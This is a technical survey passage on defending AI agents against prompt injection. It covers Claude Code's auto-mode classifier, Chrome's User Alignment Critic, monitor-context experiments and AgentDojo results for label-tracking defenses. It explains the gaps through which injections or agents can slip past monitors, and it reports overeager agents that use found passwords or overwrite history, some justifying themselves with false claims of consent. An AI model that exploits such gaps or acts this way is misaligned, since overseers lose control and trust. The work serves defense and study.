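Robust declassification accepts any release that an attacker didn't influence. Suppose the invoice assistant's developer misunderstands a request and programs it to email every agreed price to every supplier on Monday mornings. No supplier can influence these emails, so the release is robust. The definition also becomes easier to satisfy as a system leaks more. Once a passive attacker can distinguish every pair of secrets, s₀(m) = s₀(n) is never true for two different secrets m and n, so the condition is always satisfied.

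Myers and colleagues suggest combining robustness with other conditions, such as delimited release. For the invoice assistant, one rule could limit a release to the price of a supplier's own order, and robustness would keep suppliers from manipulating that rule.

The standing rules that Claude Code users write to let commands run without approval can also pass the test, however broad they are, and so can an administrator's configuration error. AWS's preview documentation advises administrators to set an option to "ignore" so that applications can't use tags to bypass the enforced guardrail, but the accompanying sample policy sets it to "honor". An administrator who copied the sample would let every application exempt parts of its own input, with no attacker involved.

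Trusted people can also pass on an attacker's influence. If a supplier's email persuades an accounts clerk that the supplier has changed banks, and the clerk approves the new account, the system records a trusted decision. The labels can't represent what the clerk had been reading. An approval screen can help by reading the existing account directly from the company's records and showing it next to the new one, instead of showing the agent's explanation for the change. The clerk could then call the supplier on a number the company already had.

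## Monitors deliberately kept from reading untrusted text

Designers can keep untrusted text from misleading an automated monitor by not showing it that text. An approval screen that omits the agent's explanation protects the clerk in the same way, since the explanation might be misleading. Anthropic uses this approach for monitors in Claude Code's auto mode, and Google does so in Chrome.

### Why a monitor might be safer without the text

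Withholding untrusted text from a monitor removes the direct route by which an injection could take it over. Suppose the monitor sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls. As long as those stay the same, changing the untrusted text that the agent reads can't change the monitor's verdict, so an attacker gains nothing by addressing the monitor in a web page.

The verdict still depends on x indirectly, because the agent chooses its calls after reading the page. If A describes how the agent chooses, then a = A(u, x) and the verdict is f(u, A(u, x)), so the design doesn't achieve noninterference. An attacker can also pass text to the monitor in a call's arguments, such as the body of a message, but only after taking over the agent, and the call must then look like something the user wanted.

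The monitor can often reach a correct verdict from the call alone. Anthropic gives the example of a file that tells the agent to send the project's secrets to a web address "for validation". The monitor never receives the file, but it can still block a call that would send secrets to an outside address the user didn't mention.

Withholding the agent's own prose from the monitor helps even when there is no outside attacker. An agent trying to finish a task may write that the user implicitly approved an action earlier, or that it owns the files it is about to delete. A monitor that doesn't see these claims has to judge the action itself, which also helps if the model is concealing its real reasons.

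### How auto mode decides what to check

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in late March 2026. Until then, users either approved commands and edits one at a time, restricted the agent with a sandbox, or turned off the prompts altogether. Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run immediately. So do actions that match the user's own allow rules.
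2. File writes and edits inside the project folder also run without a check.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, outside tools, file operations elsewhere on the computer and the creation of subagents, which are helper agents that do part of a task.

Users' allow rules could have left the third tier with little to check. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 5% of active command-line users allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, such as Python, to run any code. Auto mode therefore suspends rules that allow all shell commands, interpreters with any arguments, or package managers' "run" commands. It restores them when the user leaves auto mode. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests, still apply in auto mode.

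Claude Code's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Its first stage gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the first stage would block the action, a second stage reads the same input, reasons step by step and may allow it. The agent receives any refusal as a tool result and looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

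Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action by what it would do, however harmless the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script. It should also treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit the agent to delete a batch of them.

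The agent still reads tool results, so the separate probe scans them first and adds a warning to anything suspicious. To succeed, an injection has to take over the agent, either undetected by the probe or despite its warning, and then produce a call that the classifier accepts. The probe and the classifier read different data, so they are less likely to fail on the same attack.

Delegation creates another opening for attacks, because a subagent's classifier treats the main agent's instructions as user messages. Without a check, the main agent could pass on an instruction from a web page as if the user had authorised it. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, while it can still see the user's original request. It also reviews the subagent's work at the end, in case something it read has hijacked the subagent. If this second review finds a problem, the classifier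 adds a warning to the results but still delivers them.

### How often the classifier is wrong

In addition to the two tests mentioned earlier, Anthropic ran the classifier on synthetic attempts to leak data:

| Test set | Size | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
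| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but exceeds its authority, for example by using a password it happened to find. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. It already had the relevant words, so tool results would probably not have helped. Anthropic has since tightened the rules on consent. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, "you can force-push" no longer clears a block on overwriting history unless the user also names the branch. User messages can no longer approve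 sending confidential data outside.

The August 2026 study of 1,053 paid testers also measured how auto mode handled the planted commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, while the testers rejected 143:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Unlike the testers, the classifier did no worse in longer sessions. But the commands in this study were recognizably dangerous without any context, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would judge actions whose danger depends on information it doesn't receive.

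Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

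The prompt-injection test by Trajectory Labs is weak evidence for the classifier, because Anthropic's models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it.

### What the classifier can't tell apart

Withholding tool results from a monitor removes its record of where a value came from. In Anthropic's example, the agent proposes to act on "job abc123", which the user never named. The agent may have found the identifier in a database or made it up. The proposed call is the same in both cases, so the monitor can't enforce a policy that permits only the first. Anthropic accepts this loss to make the monitor more resistant to prompt injection.

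Someone still has to decide what happens when the classifier lacks a fact it needs. Auto mode's defaults differ from case to case:

| Missing fact | Default | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a job that the agent picked belongs to the user | Block | The user has to name the job |
| Which folder a delete command refers to, if it uses a variable that no visible command has set | Block | The agent has to write out the exact path |
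| Whether a code repository is public, if neither its address nor the user's messages indicate this | Assume it is private | Confidential material may go to a public repository |

The last case can arise even when the agent has looked up the answer. Anthropic explains that the classifier doesn't receive the lookup's output in the requests that Claude Code itself sends.

The classifier can also lose access to trusted text. It finds a user's instruction, such as "don't push", by rereading the conversation before each action, so the instruction may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything the agent must never do.

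Shell commands cause a more general problem, because their effects depend on files that the command doesn't show. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which is normally used to delete old build files and recompile a project. The project's Makefile, a file of build instructions, determines what the command deletes. The same command can remove only the build files in one workspace but also remove the source code and the project's history in another.

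Auto mode can handle part of this problem. If the agent wrote the Makefile, the classifier can read its contents in an earlier tool call. If the Makefile came with the project, the classifier cannot read it, because its contents appear only in a tool result, which the classifier does not see, and only if the agent opened the file.

Wu and colleagues tested this weakness with 102 tasks in which a tool supplied with the project secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. They used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as auto mode's classifier, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than Anthropic's models. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the system blocked 3.9% of the harmless versions.

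They then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper. It saves a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command without network access and records what changes. A language model reads a short report of these changes and decides whether to keep the result or restore the snapshot. With the same agent and judging model, harm fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked 2.0% of the twins. On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, harm fell less, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

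Caper can observe only one run, so it may miss a tool that waits before doing damage. It also can't undo anything outside the snapshot, so it can't rehearse a payment unless the payment service offers a way to do so.

### What has changed since launch

Auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The broad tiers remain, but Anthropic has changed several exemptions:

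- Edits to certain protected files inside the project now go to the classifier, even if an allow rule covers them. These files include Git's internal records and configuration files that can make other programs run code.
- In interactive sessions, the first file read outside the working folders now requires the user's permission.
- Auto mode also sets aside rules that allow the agent to create subagents without review.
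- The classifier reviews messages that one agent sends to another.
- In an option called Code Mode, the agent writes a program that calls tools. The classifier reads the program once, and the individual tool calls inside it skip review.

Code Mode makes the missing information harder to recover. If a program searches for old files and deletes whatever it finds, the classifier reads the same program whether the search will return temporary files or the company's only backup. Without Code Mode, the agent would propose the deletion after the search, and the classifier could at least read the file names in the command.

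Narrow allow rules still let commands skip the classifier. Anthropic warns that such a rule may match a command with a destructive argument that the rule's author didn't foresee. It has added a setting, `classifyAllShell`, that suspends all allow rules for shell commands. With the setting on, the classifier checks more commands, but users wait longer for routine ones.

Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now also runs a status check and tells the classifier whether there is any. This addition is narrow, much like the restricted types in FIDES. Someone who can change project files can change the answer, but can't use it to send the classifier an argument.

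Other additions to what the classifier reads contain free text. It now reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent that is often stored in the project's repository. Anyone who can get a change into that file can write text that both the agent and its monitor will read. Anthropic avoids the same risk elsewhere by ignoring auto-mode rules stored in the repository, because a downloaded project could otherwise supply its own permissions. Reading CLAUDE.md is reasonable for a company's own code, but riskier for an unfamiliar project from the internet.

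Developers can also attach notes to a tool result for the classifier to read. A hook, a small program that runs after the tool, could look up who owns job abc123 and add only the note "owned by this user". The classifier would then know who owns the job without seeing the rest of the result. If the hook copied the job's description instead, it would expose the classifier to the kind of untrusted text that Anthropic deliberately kept from it.

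The classifier also now reads more untrusted text in its final check on subagents. In the launch description, it reviewed a subagent's actions, but in the current documentation it also reviews the subagent's final report. The subagent may have read hostile text, so its report could mislead the classifier. The damage is limited because the report can at most prevent a warning at this point.

In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions together with the main model's requests. The documented removal of tool results applies to the separate requests that Claude Code sends, so it doesn't establish whether the server's check reads tool results. Claude Code denies any action for which the server gives no verdict.

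### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google further limits its monitor's input. Chrome's agent has a planner, a model that reads web pages and proposes each step. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. The Critic receives only metadata about the action and no "unfiltered" web content. If it rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planner, which can return control to the user after repeated failures. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the same restriction in Chrome's current auto browse feature.

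The two designs share an aim but differ in several ways:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Chrome's User Alignment Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the action | The full tool call, including commands and message text | Metadata only |
| Actions that skip the monitor | Most reads, project edits and actions that match allow rules | None in Google's description |
| Scan of incoming text | Adds a warning, and the agent continues | Can prevent actions based on the suspicious text |
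| Role of the user | Takes over after repeated refusals | Also confirms purchases, payments and messages |

An attacker has less room to address the monitor in metadata than in a full tool call, but metadata may also leave out the harmful part of an action. If it shows that the agent is sending a message but omits the text, the Critic can't distinguish a polite reply from one that contains a password. Google doesn't list the metadata fields, and some may come from the page, such as a button's label or a link's address. The protection depends on how Chrome filters any that do.

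The Critic also can't check whether an action fits the user's request when that depends on a page's contents. If the user asks for the cheapest T-shirt and a misleading page makes the planner choose an expensive one, "Add this T-shirt to the cart" still appears to fit the request. The invoice assistant would have the same problem if the amount came from a supplier's web page.

Chrome covers some of these gaps with rules about websites. For each task, a gating function decides which sites are relevant. In the full design, the agent may read one set of sites but click or type only on a smaller set, which limits where it can send what it has read. The gating function, like the Critic, doesn't read untrusted web content. Another check, in ordinary code, restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones, because a web address can carry private data. The first version of the design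 tracked only the sites where the agent could act.

Like label checks, these rules control where data may go without judging what it means. Chrome also asks the user about purchases and payments. The user can read the page and notice a wrong price, but this helps only if they look carefully, which auto mode's testers rarely did.

Parker describes automated attacks that Google uses to test these defences, but gives no error rates for the Critic. Without them, readers cannot tell whether the Critic's narrower view makes it more or less accurate than Anthropic's classifier.

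### Do monitors do better with less to read?

Anthropic says it chose what the classifier sees partly on the basis of experiments. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier perform worse on the overeager actions. When the classifier saw only tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

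Anthropic published no figures for this comparison. It reports only the combined effect of adding prose and tool results, so we can't tell which one made the results worse. Its explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to justify itself. This is plausible, but the test concerned overeager agents and didn't measure resistance to injection.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. A study of sabotage by Arike and others found that monitors often do better when they receive less, according to Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. But their own results mostly point the other way. They compared monitors on two kinds of misuse. In one, a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and in the other, a tool result contains an injection. The table uses the same score as the earlier test of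 conversation monitors, with 0.5 for guessing, and the monitor is Google's Gemma 4 model:

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split requests | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| The whole conversation | The agent's action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| The whole conversation | The intent behind the tasks | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| The first request and quotes chosen by another model | How suspicious the agent is | 0.953 | 0.990 |

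When asked the same question, the monitor did better with the whole conversation, but the choice of question mattered even more. In the injection test, the harmless conversations also contained an injected instruction, which the agent refused to follow. A monitor that looked for malicious text therefore found it in both the harmful and harmless conversations, while one that judged the agent's action could tell them apart. This supports Anthropic's decision to judge what the agent does, but it doesn't show that the monitor must be kept from reading tool results.

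The comparison isn't a direct test of auto mode. The smallest view left out the user's request and the earlier tool calls, both of which Anthropic includes in its monitor's view. The attacks also targeted the agent, and Pramod and colleagues caution that their main results don't measure robustness against a deliberate adversary. If an injection were written to deceive the monitor, a monitor that reads everything might do worse than one that reads less.

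The quotes in the last row are a compromise. They shorten the text that the final judge reads, but a model still has to read the whole conversation to choose them. An injection could influence that choice or appear among the quotes.

Wu and colleagues varied the amount of context and the evidence separately. Their monitor read either the command alone or the full dialogue, which included shortened tool results. In some versions, it also received Caper's report of what the command had done:

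| What the monitor reads | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without a report of the command's effects, giving the monitor more context reduced harm but increased false alarms. With the report, the monitor that read less did better on both measures. The difference in harm needs confirmation, because it is only one task against eight, from a single run of each. The benefit of the effects report is much clearer, though the report had to describe real effects. When a model instead predicted the effects from the command and its files, harm fell to 3.9%, but the monitor still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

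Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety problems, also suggests that monitors catch more attacks when given the right additional information. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its environment, including the state of the repository and rules for handling data. The share of Apollo's attacks that the classifier missed, including those in a set Anthropic never received, fell from 12% to 7%.

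These results are compatible if the source and relevance of the information matter more than its length. The agent's arguments and an outsider's text can mislead a monitor, while a fact established by trusted code can let it tell apart runs that otherwise look the same.

Caper's report shows how files have changed, so an attacker who controls a file might include text aimed at the monitor. Wu and colleagues tell the monitor to ignore instructions in the evidence, but neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who tries this. In a further test, they removed the changed text from the report and kept facts such as which files had changed. For the monitor with the full dialogue, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7% and false alarms from 1.0% to 2.9%. The monitor still did better than it did with no report. However, the reduced report still contains file names, which outsiders may be able to choose.

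## What exemptions gain and cost in experiments

Researchers can measure an exemption's effects by running the same agent with and without the exemption, then comparing how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed. The usual benchmark is AgentDojo, which Costa and colleagues used for FIDES and Garby and colleagues used for RANDORI.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments, each with its own tools and made-up data:

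| Suite | User tasks | Attacker goals | Example of a user task | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | Count today's appointments | Email a security code to an outsider |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | Invite someone whose address is on her website | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
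| Banking | 16 | 9 | Pay the bill in a text file | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |

Each security test pairs a user task with an attacker's goal from the same suite. The original version of the benchmark had 629 pairs, and it has since grown to more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The benchmark puts the attacker's text in a place where an outsider could plausibly write and the agent will look, such as the body of an email.

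Ordinary code then inspects the simulated bank account or mailbox to see what the agent did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three scores:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effects.
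- **Attack success rate** is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

An exemption should raise benign utility if it is useful and the attack success rate if it is dangerous. But a dangerous exemption raises the attack success rate only if one of the tested attacks uses it. Debenedetti and colleagues warned against relying on a fixed set of attacks, since it is easy to build a defense that stops only those attacks, but many later studies have still used the fixed set.

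### RANDORI with and without endorsement

The most direct evidence comes from a test in which Garby and colleagues took away RANDORI's ability to endorse data and left its label checks on. They used the banking suite and ran everything three times, for a total of 48 runs without attacks and 432 with attacks per model:

| Model | Endorsement | Tasks completed, no attack (95% interval) | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks resisted |
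|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-plus | Yes | 75% (55–95%) | 63.4% | 432 of 432 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | No | 62.5% (38–87%) | 60.2% | 432 of 432 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Yes | 64.6% (43–87%) | 59.5% | 432 of 432 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | No | 54.2% (31–78%) | 56.2% | 432 of 432 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 75% (56–94%) | 65% | 430 of 432 |

The intervals with and without endorsement overlap widely, so the scores alone don't establish that endorsement helps. There are only 16 tasks, and repeating a task adds little independent evidence.

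The loss is still probably real, because its cause is clear. In three of the tasks, which account for nine of the 48 runs, the agent must read a file and then do something that requires trusted data. This is impossible without endorsement. Without it, the agent completed six fewer runs with Qwen and five fewer with MiMo, and two of the three tasks were difficult even with it. The size of the loss therefore depends on how many such tasks the benchmark includes. Without endorsement, an assistant that only pays bills from files would fail at nearly all its tasks, while one that only summarises transactions might be unaffected.

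The table can't show how much endorsement weakens security, because Qwen and MiMo resisted every attack with or without it, and Garby and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.2, the only model that failed, without endorsement. They do report that the label checks block the successful attack when the agent can't endorse.

RANDORI failed in two of 1,296 attacked runs (0.15%), but both failures came from the same pair, the one with the replaced bill. GPT-5.2 attempted that pair three times and failed twice. An attacker who knows that a company pays bills this way would have a success rate closer to two in three than to 0.15%.

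Most of the other pairs barely test the endorsements. In 97 of the 144, the attack needs a tool call or file that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, and RANDORI finishes writing its program before it opens any real file. Only the remaining 47 pairs test the labels, and even a perfect score on them is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7.6%.

### CaMeL with its checks on and off

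CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers introduced in 2025, also plans by writing code. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program without reading untrusted data, and a quarantined model extracts from that data any values the program needs. The interpreter that runs the program checks the values' labels against a policy before each tool call.

Turning off the policy checks exempts every call from the label rules, although the privileged model still doesn't read the untrusted text. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL both ways on the banking suite:

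| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed, no attack (95% interval) | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% (43–90%) | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% (11–64%) | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% (49–92%) | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% (11–64%) | 0 of 357 |

This very broad exemption nearly doubled the number of completed tasks and let through five attacks in 622 runs. Separating the two models evidently stops most of AgentDojo's attacks by itself.

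Two of the five successful attacks show how the separation can fail. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named. The program then carried out the attacker's instructions, even though the privileged model never read them.

RANDORI with endorsement completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with no checks, and far more than CaMeL with checks. Endorsement explains only part of RANDORI's lead over CaMeL with checks. On MiMo, that lead was 27 points with endorsement and about 17 points without it. RANDORI also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and the two agents use different prompts and programming languages.

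The pattern also appears outside banking. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, a system that enforces similar rules through a programming language's type checker. On the Slack suite, it completed 15 of 21 tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with policies. TypeGuard's developers argue that many of the lost tasks require information flows that no secure policy would allow. If so, part of the drop occurs because AgentDojo scores the agent's correct refusals to do something unsafe as failures.

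### FIDES on models from 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all four suites in 2025, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which are now well behind current models. They compared it with a basic planner that puts every tool result straight into the model's context. With GPT-4o and no attacks, the planners completed these shares of the tasks:

| Suite | Basic, checks off | FIDES, checks off | Basic, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
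|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 63.5% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 50.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 65.0% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 63.8% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of suites | 84.3% | 60.6% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

With the checks on, FIDES gained 8 points on average by hiding untrusted text in variables, and 16 with o1. Hiding the text hurt results in the travel suite, because the policy let many tools run after the agent had read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaked. The basic planner therefore lost nothing there, while FIDES still had to work with variables.

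The loss from that extra machinery is clearest with the checks off, when it was 23.7 points with GPT-4o but only 6.3 with o1, which was better at using variables. Costa and colleagues give the smaller figure in their introduction. Current models may lose even less, so these results are better evidence that the loss depends on the model than of how large it is today.

With the checks on, AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them by hand and reclassified all three, leaving none. Across all the planners, they discounted successes for several reasons. Sometimes AgentDojo had counted a call that the policy blocked. In other cases, the attack made the agent do something the policy permits, such as sending a Slack message with no link. They were clearly right to exclude the blocked calls. Excluding the permitted actions is reasonable if the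 aim is to test whether FIDES enforces its policy, but it hides the cases in which an exemption in the policy lets an attacker through.

The labels are a related problem, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. No attack in the test could therefore come through a field wrongly labeled as trusted. A developer doesn't have a list of the attacks an agent will face. If someone labeled the invoice assistant's data this way, the delivery note would count as untrusted only if the benchmark already had an attack that used delivery notes.

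### Narrower exemptions and human endorsement

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares a strict rule with a more permissive one on all four AgentDojo suites, using the benchmark's standard GPT-4o agent and repeating the whole benchmark five times. The strict rule, taken from FIDES, blocks consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text. The more permissive rule, a provenance policy, can still allow such an action if the user asked for that kind of effect and the recipient or target comes from an acceptable source. It exempts particular steps without making any source trusted as a whole.

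| Rule | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Strict | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Provenance | 62.5% | 0.9% |

In all three rows, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results. The more permissive rule recovered more than half of the lost tasks, with almost no change in successful attacks. The agent didn't have FIDES's variables, so the strict row doesn't measure FIDES itself. The researchers wrote the provenance policy themselves for a benchmark whose tasks are public, so a company that writes rules for requests it hasn't seen yet will probably block more legitimate actions or allow more harmful ones.

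Another approach lets the user grant the exemption. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES into an agent called Prudentia, which can ask the user to endorse a piece of data before the agent reads it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With OpenAI's o4-mini, FIDES completed 75.7% of AgentDojo's tasks and needed a total of 36.8 human decisions on those tasks, while Prudentia completed 73.2% and needed 19.2.

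Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons overstated how much label checks limit agents. Those studies counted a task as failed if the secured agent needed approval for any step, but let the unsecured agent take every step without approval. Many real products ask for approval before consequential actions. If the unsecured agent must also ask, label checks let an agent do more on its own. With o3-mini and no human decisions allowed, the basic agent completed 24.3% of tasks, the same agent with labels 35.5%, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%.

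Kolluri and colleagues report no successful attacks because they assume that a person would notice and reject a malicious action. But Anthropic's users approved nearly every request, and a mistaken endorsement does more damage than a mistaken approval because an endorsement covers all ten items on the list. Prudentia doesn't offer declassification in the same way. The user has to approve each call that would release private data, because Prudentia's designers thought that this decision depends too much on the situation.

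Some tasks need no exemption. On WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, the user asks the agent to comment on or upvote a post. Prudentia can do this without reading any text that other people wrote, so it needed no human decisions and no attack succeeded.

### Attacks that adapt to the defense

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses on six suites with attacks that a language model revised after learning whether earlier versions had worked. Fixed attacks often made defenses look much stronger than they were. One filter stopped every fixed attack but let through a substantial share of the revised ones. Designs that track where data came from held up much better, because rewording a text doesn't change the label recording its source. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it caused the largest loss of utility on four of the five main models.

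Filters were weakest when the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". An attacker's entry can then look like any other item. Label systems block most such tasks unless someone exempts the list by endorsing it, which would also let the attacker's entry through.

Results also depend on who writes the policy. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tested adaptive attacks against agents whose actions had to comply with a policy. No attack succeeded on any of the four suites when the researchers supplied the correct policy, but attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios when a language model selected it. RANDORI's model also chooses its own endorsements, though it does so before reading any outside text, which should help. However, RANDORI's published results come from AgentDojo's ready-made attacks rather than adaptive ones.

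Fixed attacks also become less useful for comparing defenses as models improve. Ma and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all of them with no defense installed, so every defense tested on it got a near-perfect score. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the attack has already worked. For each of 609 pairs of tasks and attacks, it inserts the attacker's tool call into the run and checks whether the enforcement code stops it. This tests an exemption better, because the model's resistance to the attack can't hide a gap in the policy.

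### Exemptions that no attack uses

Even that method covers only the attacker goals in the benchmark. Suppose a developer exempts the purchasing database and tests the invoice assistant on a benchmark with no attack through the delivery notes. If the assistant completes more tasks and the attack success rate doesn't change, the exemption would look beneficial even though any supplier could exploit it.

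Zhou and Zhang propose that evaluations should also count the unauthorised effects that remain possible, even if no agent produced them during the test. For RANDORI, a tester could list every value that the agent endorses, find the tool calls that use it, and ask what would happen if an attacker had chosen it. When the agent pays a bill from a file, the attacker could choose the account and the amount. That exposure exists every time the agent endorses the file's contents for a payment, including all the runs with Qwen and MiMo in which the attack failed.
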